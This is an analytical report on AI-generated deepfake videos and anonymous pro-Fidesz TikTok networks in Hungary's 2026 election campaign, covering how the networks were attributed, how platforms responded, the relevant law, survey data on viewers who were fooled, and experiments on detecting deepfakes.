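The pension video was a deepfake in the strict sense. Balázs Orbán, the Fidesz campaign director, posted it on Facebook on 28 October 2025. For 38 seconds, an artificial Magyar stands at a lectern and appears to say, among other things, that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions need to be taxed. Komuves (2025) notes in the Reuters report *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* that the video had no AI label. The video got about 500,000 views.

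Other people had originally said the sentences in the video. The English edition of the study by Demény and colleagues describes these speakers as individuals associated with Tisza, but the Hungarian edition more exactly calls them people who were at most loosely connected to it. The distinction affects how false the video is. If a senior Tisza politician had said the sentences, the video would have misattributed something close to party policy. But the speakers were on the edge of the party or outside it, so the deepfake took statements that were no guide to what Magyar would do and presented them as his announcement as party leader.

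The video may have been harder to rebut because it used sentences that somebody had really said. A suspicious viewer who searched for one of them might find a genuine source and conclude that the video was real, although the words came from a different speaker. The setting was also ordinary, since politicians are often filmed talking about pensions at lecterns. Lakmusz, which had not bothered to fact-check the execution film, listed this video among the more realistic and therefore more deceptive uses of AI in the campaign.

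Unlike an invented interviewee, a real politician shown in a deepfake can object to it. Magyar did so the next day, more than five months before the election, and announced a criminal complaint accusing Balázs Orbán of defamation. Balázs Orbán answered on Facebook that Magyar wanted to "silence those who uncover their real intentions". This reply defended the message and did not depend on the recording being genuine.

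Hungary's Criminal Code makes it an offence to make false audio or video recordings capable of damaging a person's reputation. Gábor Polyák, who heads the media school at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, told Komuves that both civil and criminal law offered protection against defamatory fakes, but that the courts had not yet tested it.

No decision on Magyar's complaint seems to have become public before the election. Reuters reported in February that he had filed it, while Demény and colleagues, writing in April, mention only his announcement. *Incident 1420* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, gives no outcome.

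Demény and colleagues write that a court found the claims about Tisza's intentions false. Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims* describes a defamation case over an article on the news site Index about a document that the government had used as the basis of a campaign. According to Magyar, the court found that the document had nothing to do with Tisza and that AI had invented some of the references in the article. This undermines what the deepfake of Magyar said at the lectern, but it does not settle whether Balázs Orbán broke the law by posting the video.

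Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi later tried a similar trick in a video with an AI label. István Kapitány of Tisza had said he wanted a leadership culture in which the party, once elected, would state its goals and then achieve them. Pro-government media cut the sentence so that Tisza seemed to be hiding its goals until after the election. Hidvéghi posted an AI-generated video of Kapitány speaking the shortened version. Viewers who spotted the rather inconspicuous label, as Lakmusz did, would know that the pictures were artificial, but they could still assume that the words were Kapitány's.

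### A telephone call in a thunderstorm

Viktor Orbán seldom posted AI-generated videos on his own Facebook page, but on 4 February he posted the one in which Ursula von der Leyen telephones Magyar. She speaks Hungarian into a red landline and tells him to send money to Ukraine, while rain pours and lightning flashes. He replies that they must win the election first, and after that everything will be possible. A narrator concludes that Magyar cannot say no to them. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* compares the look to *Sin City*, a film in the style of a black-and-white comic book.

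Both people in the video are real and neither said these things, so it is as much a deepfake as the pension speech. But no camera would have been in the room for such a call, and the makers did not try to make it look as if one had been. Orbán also wrote in his post that this was, for now, "only the work of artificial intelligence", but warned that it could become reality after 12 April if voters made a bad decision.

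Two weeks later Fidesz captioned the execution film in nearly the same way, calling it "only a nightmare now" that Brussels was preparing to make real. Both times, the party admitted that the scene was invented and used it to predict what Magyar would do, rather than to claim he had already done it. Fact-checkers cannot disprove such a prediction before the election.

Orbán's admission was also easily separated from the video, because he made it in the text of his post. Lakmusz counted the video itself as unlabelled. The pro-Fidesz group NEM posted the same video a few hours later and paid to promote it in 15 versions of an advert, several of which reached more than 400,000 users each. NEM's copy had 3.7 million views and Orbán's 1.8 million, so about two-thirds of their combined views came from outside the post that mentioned AI. A notice inside the picture would have stayed with every copy.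 Gulyás had used one in October 2025, according to Telex, in a clip that showed the words "AI-generated video" over an artificial Magyar raging at a computer.

The European Commission criticised the telephone video as a misleading use of AI and urged Orbán to avoid deception, according to the OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026). Meta was less concerned about a different AI-generated video of Magyar, an eight-second clip posted in November 2025. Hundreds of users reported it, but Meta concluded that it needed no AI label, according to the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's decisions.

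Few people can have thought the telephone call was real, but they may still have believed the accusation. Under the Daily News Hungary article, which described the video as AI-made in its headline, one reader commented, "The message is real though." This reader accepted the video's point while knowing that it was fake, though a single comment on an English-language site doesn't show what Hungarians in general thought.

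### The four cases side by side

| Video | Realism | Disclosure | Claim | Views on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution film | Lifelike people in an obvious drama | No AI label; caption called it a nightmare | Tisza would send Hungarians to die in Ukraine | 700,000 and 818,000 |
| Street interviews | Highly lifelike, everyday scene | No label reported | Hungarians abroad laugh about voting for Orbán | 141,000 to 330,000 each |
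| Pension speech | Lifelike, everyday scene | None | Magyar wants to tax some pensions | 500,000 |
| Telephone call | Stylised, like a comic-book film | Orbán's post mentioned AI; no label on the video | Magyar takes orders from Brussels | 1.8 million and 3.7 million |

The telephone call was the least realistic of the four videos and had by far the most views. The pension speech, which made the most specific false claim about what Magyar had said, had fewer than a tenth as many. NEM's adverts explain much of the gap, so it is not evidence that viewers preferred the artificial look, but the makers clearly did not need realism to get a large audience.

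Of the TikTok videos, BrüsszelÜzem's fake news reports come closest to the pension speech. Like the speech, they had a believable setting, no AI label and a false claim about Magyar, but their newsreader had a stiff face and blinked oddly. Hunywood's celebrity clips were easier to doubt than the speech because they had AI labels and put well-known Americans in an unlikely role. If the TikTok clips fooled people, it was probably because viewers were paying little attention, whereas the pension speech could have fooled someone who watched it closely.

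### Seventeen million plays

NEM's Christmas video shows that a view count can far exceed the number of people watching. In it, a Tisza Santa Claus leaves a family presents that harm every generation. The video had 17 million views, more than two for every registered voter in Hungary and more than the roughly 10 million for all 34 TikTok accounts that NewsGuard investigated combined. NEM promoted it in seven adverts between 23 December and 1 January, which Meta classified as political only after they had finished running. Demény and colleagues calculated from Meta's public advert archive that the adverts reached at least 1.9 million users.

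Dividing 17 million plays by 1.9 million people gives about nine plays per person, but the two numbers may not describe the same audience. The 17 million is the video's total, which can include plays by people who found it on NEM's page or through a friend, while the 1.9 million covers only people the adverts reached. If another 2 million people saw the video without an advert, the average falls to between four and five. The average could also be higher than nine, because someone who saw two of the seven adverts might be counted twice in the 1.9 million.

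It is also unclear how many people watched the execution film, whose two posts had about 1.5 million plays in total. If nobody watched it more than once and every viewer was a registered voter, it reached 19% of the electorate. At nine plays per person, it reached about 170,000 people, or 2%. The lower figure is probably too low, because repeated adverts can raise the number of plays per person and there is no report that Fidesz promoted the execution film as heavily as NEM promoted its Santa Claus video. Some viewers probably scrolled on before the execution, while the girl was still at the window.

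## Who ran the accounts, and what TikTok did about them

Nobody has publicly established who ran the anonymous TikTok accounts or who paid for their videos. TikTok classed some of them as a covert influence operation, its term for coordinated accounts that hide who runs them in order to sway public debate. The evidence suggests that the operators were in Hungary and favoured Fidesz, but it does not show that the party hired them.

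### Three lists of accounts

Lee and Roache's report for NewsGuard listed 34 accounts, including Hunywood and BrüsszelÜzem, whose videos had about 10 million views. Twenty-two of them opened within two days in January 2026. None showed its owner's name, and every profile picture was an AI-generated image or a graphic with the Hungarian flag. In the same week as the NewsGuard report, Lakmusz reported on 17 channels of AI-generated characters, all of which had started in March.

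At most 12 accounts can be on both lists, because an account opened in January cannot be a channel launched in March. The two lists therefore contain between 39 and 51 different accounts. The overlap may well be far smaller than 12, since an overlap of 12 would require all of NewsGuard's remaining accounts to have opened in March. Lee and Roache do not say when those accounts opened.

Just before the election, Lakmusz described a network of 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages that had posted at least 3,000 videos. The 63 may include some or all of the TikTok accounts on the two earlier lists, so adding the three figures to get 114 could count some accounts twice. The 10 million views are only for the 34 accounts on NewsGuard's list, and Lakmusz's digest gives no view total for the larger network.

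### How investigators recognise a network

In NewsGuard's case, the creation dates were the strongest sign of coordination. Assuming all 34 accounts opened between 1 January and 16 March, unconnected owners would have opened about one every two days. Instead, 22 opened within two days. A party's appeal to its supporters could also cause a rush of new accounts, but it would not explain why all the owners hid their identities.

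Profile pictures can be equally good evidence that accounts are connected. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts attacking the Moldovan president, Maia Sandu, and her party. Most of them used identical or nearly identical pictures. The Hungarian flag is weaker evidence, since many unconnected people put it on their profiles.

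Comparing the pages' posts helped Lakmusz connect them. The videos were similar in length, the pages posted at a similar rate, and some descriptions used similar wording to warn that the content was AI-generated.

EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next?* (2026) gives figures from FACT's study of repetitive comments on 19 live broadcasts that Orbán hosted on TikTok between 18 and 29 March. The researchers collected over 257,000 comments from more than 12,500 users, or about 20 each. The repeated comments could have come from software or from real supporters pasting text they had received. These commenters were a separate matter from the accounts that posted AI-generated videos.

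None of these signs shows who is paying. A party office, a marketing company working for a client and a volunteer with good software could all open accounts in batches and reuse the same text. TikTok can see things outsiders can't, such as the devices and internet addresses people use to log in, but even those help identify the operator, not necessarily a client.

An account's political message is not a reliable guide to who runs it either. The Facebook page that promoted the Two-Tailed Dog Party, for example, did so without the party's consent. Voltsichina and colleagues found that this page and three others ran 662 adverts aimed at the same five municipalities, using very similar techniques, but they declined to claim that the four pages had a common origin.

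### The evidence for a link to Fidesz

All three lists consist of accounts that helped Fidesz, but only Lakmusz found evidence pointing to particular people. Roughly half of the pages in its initial search followed a TikTok channel linked to a celebrity close to the government. They also followed a journalist at a pro-government newspaper who had trained at Megafon, a network of pro-government influencers. It is odd for dozens of supposedly unconnected pages to follow the same two accounts, but anyone can follow a public account, so this does not prove that either person knew about the pages. Lakmusz concluded that it was hard to tell who was behind them.

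TikTok's reports suggest that the operators of at least some accounts were in Hungary. When NewsGuard asked TikTok about accounts it had found, the company said they belonged to an operation "that we had previously disrupted". The closest match is a network that TikTok removed in February. That network operated from Hungary and used AI-generated content to spread criticism of Tisza, according to the Hungarian media regulator NMHH's review of the campaign, *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026). The two are probably the same, but TikTok did not say so.

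Fake accounts were already promoting Fidesz on Facebook. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) reports that Telex found about 2,000 fake pages and profiles liking Fidesz politicians' posts in a coordinated way. Somebody on Orbán's side was therefore able and willing to run such a network, but there is no published evidence that the same people ran the TikTok accounts.

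In August 2026 the office of Magyar, by then prime minister, filed a criminal complaint against Orbán over the creation of social media content, according to Gazeta.pl's *Miliardy forintów na media społecznościowe Orbana. Władze ujawniają szczegóły umowy*. The headline refers to a contract worth billions of forints. The complaint is only an accusation, and a contract for Orbán's own social media would not show who ran anonymous accounts. No inquiry is known to have connected the contract to those accounts. Invoices and payment records would be much better evidence of a connection than profile pictures.

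### The evidence for a link to Russia

On 10 March Magyar accused Fidesz of preparing a smear campaign with the help of Russian intelligence, mainly on TikTok, using methods tested in Moldova. NewsGuard's findings, published ten days later, seemed consistent with his accusation. NewsGuard had earlier uncovered 50 anonymous TikTok accounts attacking Sandu in Moldova. EDMO also notes that the network that Lakmusz found used methods similar to those of operations linked to Russia.

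The resemblance is weak evidence, because anyone who has read about the Moldovan accounts can copy them. Lee and Roache could not trace the origin of the Hungarian ones. The Kremlin and Orbán's government denied Russian interference, but they would have done so whether or not it had occurred. Szilárd Teczár, a journalist at Lakmusz, estimated that at least 90% of the campaign's disinformation came from within Hungary (Desmarais, 2026, *Fabricating proof*). His figure is an experienced observer's judgement of the whole campaign, not a count of TikTok accounts, but it is consistent with TikTok locating the February network in Hungary.

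Two operations that researchers do attribute to Russia were also active during the campaign, but they worked differently from the pro-Fidesz TikTok accounts. Matryoshka, the source of the fake Microsoft report, also used the name of the French newspaper Le Monde to claim that a Ukrainian artist had been poisoning Hungarian dogs. Bot Blocker, a group that tracks Russian disinformation, told Lakmusz that Matryoshka posts mainly on X, TikTok and Telegram, usually from real people's hijacked profiles, which go offline permanently after one or two posts. The pro-Fidesz accounts were new, had invented names and posted repeatedly.

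Most of Matryoshka's posts on X have around 100,000 views, but Bot Blocker thinks the views are probably artificial, for example from click farms, where people or machines play videos for money. Lakmusz also received links to five of the videos by email, probably from Matryoshka itself. Sending a fake to fact-checkers can help spread it, because a published correction can bring it to people who would never have come across it. Neither Lakmusz nor Bot Blocker found that the videos had reached a mass audience in Hungary.

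Storm-1516 relies more on written stories. Euronews (2026) reports that Clemson University researchers first identified it in 2023, and that it creates fake news sites and accounts posing as citizen journalists on YouTube and X. Clemson's study of the Hungarian campaign, *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026), describes an operation aligned with Storm-1516 that used invented media outlets, influencers who were probably paid, and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. One of its best-known stories claimed that Magyar had insulted Donald Trump. The story spread widely on X, which has about 790,000 monthly users in Hungary, compared with TikTok's 3.6 million.

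In the last week of the campaign, one Facebook page promoted two fake articles about Magyar. One claimed he was planning a coup if Tisza lost. The other, on a copy of Tisza's website, claimed the party would bring back conscription. Lakmusz found the articles had reached tens of thousands of people, partly through adverts. The same page had earlier promoted AI-generated content showing Magyar in dirty trousers, which another monitoring group, the Gnida Project, attributed to Storm-1516. The articles' reach was similar in scale to Lakmusz's estimate for the 17 TikTok channels, so Russian material was not always negligible. But Teczár told Desmarais that many of the Russian campaigns were in English and on X, where they would have reached few Hungarian voters.

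### What TikTok removed, and when

TikTok publishes monthly reports on the covert influence operations it removes. NMHH collected the entries on Hungary. When it wrote its review in May, no other large platform had published comparable figures for the campaign. Follower counts are from when TikTok removed the accounts.

| Removed | Accounts | Followers | Operated from | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
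| November 2025 | 95 | 131,342 | Hungary | Promoted Fidesz on several platforms |
| December 2025 | 28 | 18,247 | Hungary | Promoted Fidesz; liked and shared its own posts |
| February 2026 | 107 | 37,070 | Hungary | Attacked Tisza with AI-generated content |
| February 2026 | 45 | 47,114 | Ukraine | Posed as news sites to discredit Orbán and other European politicians |
| March 2026 | 91 | 246 | Hungary | Attacked Tisza under invented identities |
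| March 2026 | 62 | 1,452 | Hungary | Attacked Fidesz, using AI-generated profile pictures |

By the time NewsGuard inquired in March, TikTok had announced the removal of four networks in four months. These must be the four in the table from November to February, so one of them opposed Orbán and operated from Ukraine. Over the whole period, the four networks that helped Fidesz had 321 of the 428 accounts, or 75%. The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow* quotes TikTok as saying that some of the smaller networks were critical of Fidesz. That is fair by number of accounts, but the Ukrainian network had more followers than any other except the one removed in November.

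The 91 accounts removed in March had fewer than three followers each, but they may still have had many views because the For You feed does not depend on followers. The entries NMHH reproduces give no view counts. They also do not name the accounts, which makes it difficult to match them with the lists from NewsGuard and Lakmusz.

After Lee and Roache sent TikTok a sample of the accounts NewsGuard had found, TikTok confirmed on 18 March that they were part of a covert influence operation and said it had banned them. It is unclear whether the ban covered all 34 accounts or only the sample. If the accounts did belong to the February network, TikTok missed the 22 opened in January when it removed the rest. The accounts stayed up until journalists asked about them.

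Six of the 17 channels Lakmusz identified disappeared within days of 17 March, though Lakmusz does not say in its digest whether TikTok or their owners removed them. By April, Lakmusz was reporting that TikTok kept deleting accounts from the larger network and that new ones kept appearing. The network's Facebook pages stayed online almost without interruption.

Deleted TikTok accounts are easy to replace, because the operator can upload the same videos to a new account and does not need followers to be seen. Deleting accounts still interrupts a campaign, and losing a few days could matter in the last weeks before an election. To stop the campaign altogether, TikTok would have to recognise the operator or the videos when they reappeared.

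The Record reports that TikTok had also banned more than 300 accounts since December for impersonating candidates and elected officials, and removed thousands of videos that broke its election rules. Daily News Hungary's *TikTok now warns users of Hungarian government-related content* reports that TikTok labelled the profiles of pro-government outlets such as Origo and Magyar Nemzet as state-controlled media. The label was useful for a newspaper's channel, but TikTok could not apply it to a fake news programme whose owner it did not know.

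### TikTok's rules and EU law

In April 2026 TikTok's rules were stricter than the law. According to Demény and colleagues, creators had to label AI-generated content, and TikTok removed misleading AI content that imitated an authoritative source or misrepresented what a public figure had done. BrüsszelÜzem's unlabelled news reports appear to have broken both rules. Hunywood's clips of Johnny Depp had labels, but even labelled content was not allowed to misrepresent a public figure. Demény and colleagues found it hard to tell exactly which content TikTok prohibited, because its election rules focused on falsehoods that might stop people voting or disrupt the result.

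TikTok said it banned the accounts NewsGuard identified for breaking its rule against covert influence operations. That rule would have applied even if real actors had read the scripts instead of AI, so an operator could correctly label every video as AI-generated and still lose the account for hiding who ran it.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not ban disinformation or deepfakes. Article 16 requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms, including TikTok, to assess the risks their services pose to elections and to take reasonable, effective measures against them. Only the European Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35, so a voter who saw a fake newsreader could report the video to TikTok but could not use those articles to have it taken down.

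NMHH was Hungary's Digital Services Coordinator, but it could not order a platform to remove content, and it could supervise only companies established in Hungary, which TikTok and Meta are not. When people wrote to it about the Fidesz execution film, it replied that it had no jurisdiction. It later said it had received no indication of any incident or systemic risk that required it to act. That statement is poor evidence that nothing went wrong, because NMHH had no authority to identify disinformation and the fact-checkers were sending their reports elsewhere.

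Many of those reports went through the rapid response system, a channel through which fact-checkers and civil society groups alert platforms to suspicious content during an election. It began operating for Hungary on 16 March. NMHH writes that the Commission is not involved in the system, but Voltsichina and colleagues write that the Commission activates and coordinates it. The day before the vote, Jim Jordan, chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee, published a letter calling the system a tool for censoring Orbán's supporters. NMHH and EDMO both say, however, that the platforms decide what to remove, under their own rules.

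### Hungarian law and the AI Act

Hungary had no law on the use of AI in political campaigns, and private individuals did not have to label AI-generated videos. The law treated AI as a tool, so anyone who used it to defame someone was as liable as if they had used a pen. Balázs Orbán had posted the pension speech under his own name, so Magyar knew whom to accuse. Someone defamed by an anonymous account would first have to find out who ran it. A video in which an invented football fan merely says he distrusts Tisza is probably not defamatory.

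Electoral law required campaign publications to name their publisher, but its detailed rules were written for newspapers and broadcasters, and Hungarian law counts social media platforms as neither. The National Election Commission ruled on several complaints about posts, but none ended in a final decision that an allegation was false. NMHH thought the question of whether the commission could order a platform to take down a post still needed examining.

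The EU rules on political advertising did not help either, because Hungary had no working authority to enforce them during the official campaign, according to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a briefing by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties).

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires clear labelling of deepfakes, which Hungarian law did not. Demény and colleagues say it applies from 2 August 2026, nearly four months after the election. If the EU kept to that date, the duty is now in force. NMHH is one of the two Hungarian authorities responsible for supervising the Act. The duty covers those who develop AI systems or use them to make content. It does not expressly cover platforms that distribute the content, which remain subject to the DSA. A government could therefore penalise the maker of an unlabelled deepfake if it could identify them.

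### How the platforms answered reports

After the election, Political Capital and Alliance4Europe, a group that works against disinformation, examined how the platforms had responded to reports. In their joint study, Voltsichina and colleagues found that Meta had removed 73% of the 1,739 items Political Capital reported, but only 61% of the adverts among them. Meta usually answered within a day, and within one or two hours on election day. Google removed none of the 15 adverts Political Capital reported to it and never replied in writing, although Meta had taken down substantially identical ones.

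TikTok received a report on 105 accounts and replied that it had detected no current violations. The cases seemed to close very quickly on its reporting page. TikTok later put them under further examination but did not explain what it had checked. Voltsichina and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can tell whether it investigated properly.

Their comparison lists TikTok's removal rate as 0% beside Meta's 73%, which is misleading because the 0% covers only one report about one kind of behaviour. The 105 accounts came from FACT's research into repetitive comments, and TikTok may have decided that they belonged to real people pasting the same text. It responded very differently to the accounts NewsGuard identified, which posted AI-generated videos, and by its own figures it removed 428 accounts in six networks. None of this explains why TikTok stayed silent about the 105 accounts,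 when it could have given a reason if it was confident in its decision.

Liberties is similarly cautious. It found fewer documented problems with political advertising on TikTok than on Meta's platforms, but noted that outsiders can see much less of what happens on TikTok. The small number of known cases could mean either that TikTok enforced its rules well or that researchers could not check.

Facebook's public advert archive allows closer scrutiny, and it shows how an operator can outlast a platform that removes one item at a time. The page promoting the Two-Tailed Dog Party had at least one advert running every day for 50 days, from 20 February to 10 April. It ran 121 adverts in all, and 96% of the time when one ended, it launched another for the same video within a day. At one point it had 17 running for a single video. Meta classified all 121 as political and stopped many of them, but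 never acted against the page for the repetition.

Operators also got around removals by changing pages. By 28 February, Meta had removed ten adverts for a video about a soldier and his widow. That day, a page created on 27 February began advertising the same video. Its advert ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 users. Voltsichina and colleagues describe such enforcement as a continuing burden on the operators that does not stop them. The same could be said of TikTok's deletions, except that TikTok did remove whole networks when it recognised them.

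Voltsichina and colleagues argue that the platforms may have breached Articles 34 and 35, and that Google and TikTok may also have breached Article 16 in how they handled reports. These are grounds for regulators to investigate, not findings that anyone broke the law.

### The tool TikTok introduced in November

In November 2026, TikTok introduced a "Likeness detection" tool for public figures that looks for copies of a person's face. Net Influencer reported that in an earlier test, creators first proved their identity. TikTok then scanned newly uploaded videos and showed the creators possible matches, and they could report any video they had not authorised. TikTok said it did not keep the identity documents and used the facial data only for matching and to help identify unauthorised uses.

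If the version for politicians works the same way, it would have helped Magyar find deepfakes such as the truth serum video before they spread far. He or his staff would still have had to review each match, and TikTok would have had to agree that the video broke its rules. The tool would not have helped with BrüsszelÜzem's reports, even though they showed Magyar's face, because the footage of him was real.

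## How many Hungarians said they were fooled

Between 23 and 26 March 2026, less than three weeks before the election, the pollster Medián telephoned 1,000 Hungarian adults for Political Capital and asked them about AI-generated political videos. According to Demény and colleagues, 73% had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had made or altered. Of those, 52% had at times been unsure whether they were watching real footage. Demény and colleagues also report that 37% had believed a video and later learned it was fake, but it is unclear whether this is a share of everyone surveyed or only of those who had noticed such videos.

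Among the 73% of adults who noticed AI-generated political videos, 71% saw them at least fairly often, including 28% who saw them very often. So about half of all adults (52%) saw them at least fairly often.

The survey covered all social media, so few of the videos may have come from TikTok. AI-generated videos smearing Magyar appeared an estimated 650 million times on YouTube and Facebook, according to Szakács, writing for the Reuters Institute at Oxford University. The 34 TikTok accounts that NewsGuard investigated had about 10 million views. Some of the 37% may not have been thinking of the election, since they had believed "a video", which could have been about anything.

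### Thirty-seven percent of whom?

The summary of the English edition gives the 37% in the same sentence as the 52%, right after the words "those exposed", which suggests that both figures describe the same group. The English text later attributes the 37% to "respondents", as does the Hungarian edition from Political Capital (2026). After the election, Krekó, Demény and colleagues again put the 37% next to the 52% in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, without saying whom the 37% covered.

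If the 37% figure covers all 1,000 respondents, 370 of them said they had fallen for a fake. If it covers only the 730 who had noticed AI-generated political videos, the number is about 270, or 27% of adults (0.73 × 0.37 = 0.27). Among Hungary's 8.1 million registered voters, those shares would be about 3 million and 2.2 million people.

Sampling error is smaller than the gap between the two readings. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the sample size. With 1,000 people, the margin is 3 percentage points for 37%, giving a range of 34% to 40%, and just under 3 points for 27%, giving 24% to 30%. Medián also weighted the answers to match the census by gender, age, education and type of settlement, which probably widens both ranges a little.

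The lower figure, 27%, seems somewhat more likely. Anyone who had learned that a political video on social media was fake should have been among the 73% who had seen one. If 37% of all adults had learned this, they would be 51% of that group (37 ÷ 73), almost as many as had ever felt unsure. That is possible, because a good fake may raise no doubts at the time. But 27% is safer to quote, because on either reading at least that many people said they had fallen for a fake.

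Both figures leave out people who still believe a fake, and some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit a mistake. The interviews also ended more than two weeks before polling day. On the other hand, the figures may include people who watched a genuine video, read a comment calling it AI and wrongly concluded that it had fooled them. This is probably less common than never finding out that a video was fake.

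### Why Tisza supporters noticed more of the videos

Eighty-eight percent of Tisza supporters had noticed AI-generated political videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Younger and better-educated respondents were also more likely to have noticed them, while gender and type of settlement made much less difference.

The 35-point party gap is far too large to be due to sampling error. If 800 of the 1,000 respondents named a party and split as in the previous week's poll by Medián (2026) (58% Tisza, 35% Fidesz), the survey would have included about 464 Tisza supporters and 280 Fidesz supporters. The margins of error would be about 3 points for Tisza and 6 for Fidesz.

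This could be because the two parties' supporters saw different feeds. Magyar's campaign reused some of the AI propaganda against him in its own posts, so his followers could have seen the fakes there. Fidesz supporters may also have spent less time on social media. Telex described many of the supporters Fidesz was targeting as pensioners, and older respondents noticed fewer AI-generated videos regardless of party.

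But the question counted only videos that people believed were AI-generated. A Fidesz supporter who watched ten fakes and took them all as real would have answered no. The Hungarian edition acknowledges this problem when it discusses age and education, where it describes the differences as being in exposure, "or at least" in noticing. Skill could explain part of the gap. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that people with better internet skills and stronger analytical thinking were better at spotting deepfake videos. Motive may matter too, since a Tisza supporter has more reason to be suspicious of a video in which Magyar promises to tax pensions.

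These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about how convincing the videos were, because different feeds would mean many Fidesz supporters never saw the fakes, whereas a difference in noticing would mean they saw them and suspected nothing. Feeds are unlikely to explain everything, because the ads appeared 650 million times, or about 80 times for every registered voter. Still, some people may have seen hundreds while others saw none. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to show both groups the same clips and ask how much time they spent on social media.

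Demény and colleagues do not break the 37% down by party, and because of the gap, a breakdown could easily mislead. People who are good at discovering fakes are more likely to find out that one fooled them, so the more alert group might report more mistakes.

The parties' supporters must have been closer on whether such videos were acceptable. Ninety percent of respondents called the use of AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable, and 3% found it at least somewhat acceptable. Even if everyone outside the 90% supported Fidesz, about 180 of the estimated 280 Fidesz supporters, or 64%, would still have called it entirely unacceptable.

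Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election fraud* (2025) reports a similar finding from an earlier Publicus Institute survey, in which 81% agreed that deceiving people with fake videos was election fraud, including 95% of opposition voters and 69% of Fidesz voters. The question invited agreement by describing the videos as deceptive. Neither result shows whether people could recognise a fake.

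### Tests with real and AI-generated clips

Unlike a survey, an experiment can count the mistakes that people never discover. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were genuine and half came from the AI video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is about as well as someone would do if they knew the answer for a quarter of the clips and guessed on the rest.

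*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found an average accuracy of 60% among 87 viewers, but accuracy varied widely with the type of clip. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. The makers of the Fidesz execution film also used Google's AI. However, the test included only six Veo 3 clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts, as a campaign team presumably would.

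Runway, a company that sells video generators, tested its own Gen-4.5 model on 1,043 people. Each watched 20 five-second clips, half of them real, and the average accuracy was 57.1%. Runway has an interest in showing that its videos look real, although it did not edit or select the clips. It reported that only 99 people, or 9.5%, scored at least 15 out of 20, its threshold for doing reliably better than chance. Luck could explain most of those scores, since about 8% of people would reach 15 if everyone had a 57.1% chance of being right on each clip.

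*FakeParts* (2025) gives a higher figure, 75.3%, from 80 people who each labelled 20 clips. Many of the fakes were real videos that AI had partly altered. People easily spotted obvious changes of style, but had more trouble with subtle changes to part of the picture and with smoothly moving scenes generated from text prompts.

| Study | Participants | Clips per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
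| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 18, silent | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 36, silent | 60% |
| Runway | 1,043 | 20, five seconds long | 57.1% |
| *FakeParts* | 80 | 20, many partly altered | 75.3% |

Earlier results vary even more. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy at detecting deepfake videos ranged from 58% to 89%. In another study they describe, people detected 71% of the easy fakes but only 25% of the very difficult ones. Accuracy also depends on the task. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably identified the AI-generated clip when they had a real one to compare it with, but TikTok users do not see videos in such pairs.

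None of these studies used Hungarian campaign videos. The closest match is *DF26* (2026), which tested people on AI-generated scenes of public speaking, much like the false pension speech or a fake newsreader. Participants spotted these fakes less reliably than those in two older collections, but judged real videos about equally well. Campaign videos may be easier to judge than general footage, though, because most of the campaign's realistic fakes showed people. In Runway's test, accuracy rose to between 58% and 65% for clips with faces, hands or human actions, according to TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality*.

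Sound may also have helped Hungarian viewers spot deepfakes. Odd stress or pronunciation can show that a clip is fake, but the tests by Xue and by Sarfraz were silent. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found that British participants were more suspicious of a fake witness with a British accent than of the same witness with an Indian one. The researchers suggest that people hear flaws more easily in a familiar accent. If they are right, native speakers would have an advantage in detecting artificial Hungarian.

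But participants in these experiments were looking for fakes, so the tests probably overstate how many fakes people notice in their feeds.

The experiments suggest the survey's 37% is low for people who saw many realistic fakes. Xue's participants took 38.5% of the AI-generated clips as real. If each clip independently had that chance of fooling a viewer, the chance of falling for at least one of five would be 91% (1 − 0.615⁵). This calculation is too simple for Hungary, because many campaign videos were cartoons or obvious fantasies, and someone who misses one fake is more likely to miss the next. It still suggests that many people who saw several realistic fakes believed at least one and never found out.

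### Trusting oneself and doubting everyone else

In Medián's survey, 63% of respondents thought they could recognise AI-generated videos and 14% thought they could not. But only 14% thought the average user could, while more than a third thought the average user could not. These beliefs are inconsistent, because if 63% of people can recognise the videos, the average user can too.

Demény and colleagues conclude that people overestimate themselves. But the respondents were not tested, so they could just as well have been underestimating everyone else. Xue and colleagues asked participants to predict their scores before seeing any clips. On average, participants expected to get 62% right, almost exactly their actual average. Yet they placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people, so as a group they underestimated how well others would do.

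Many individual participants badly misjudged how well they would do. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, which is worse than guessing. The top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. A person's confidence therefore gave little indication of their score.

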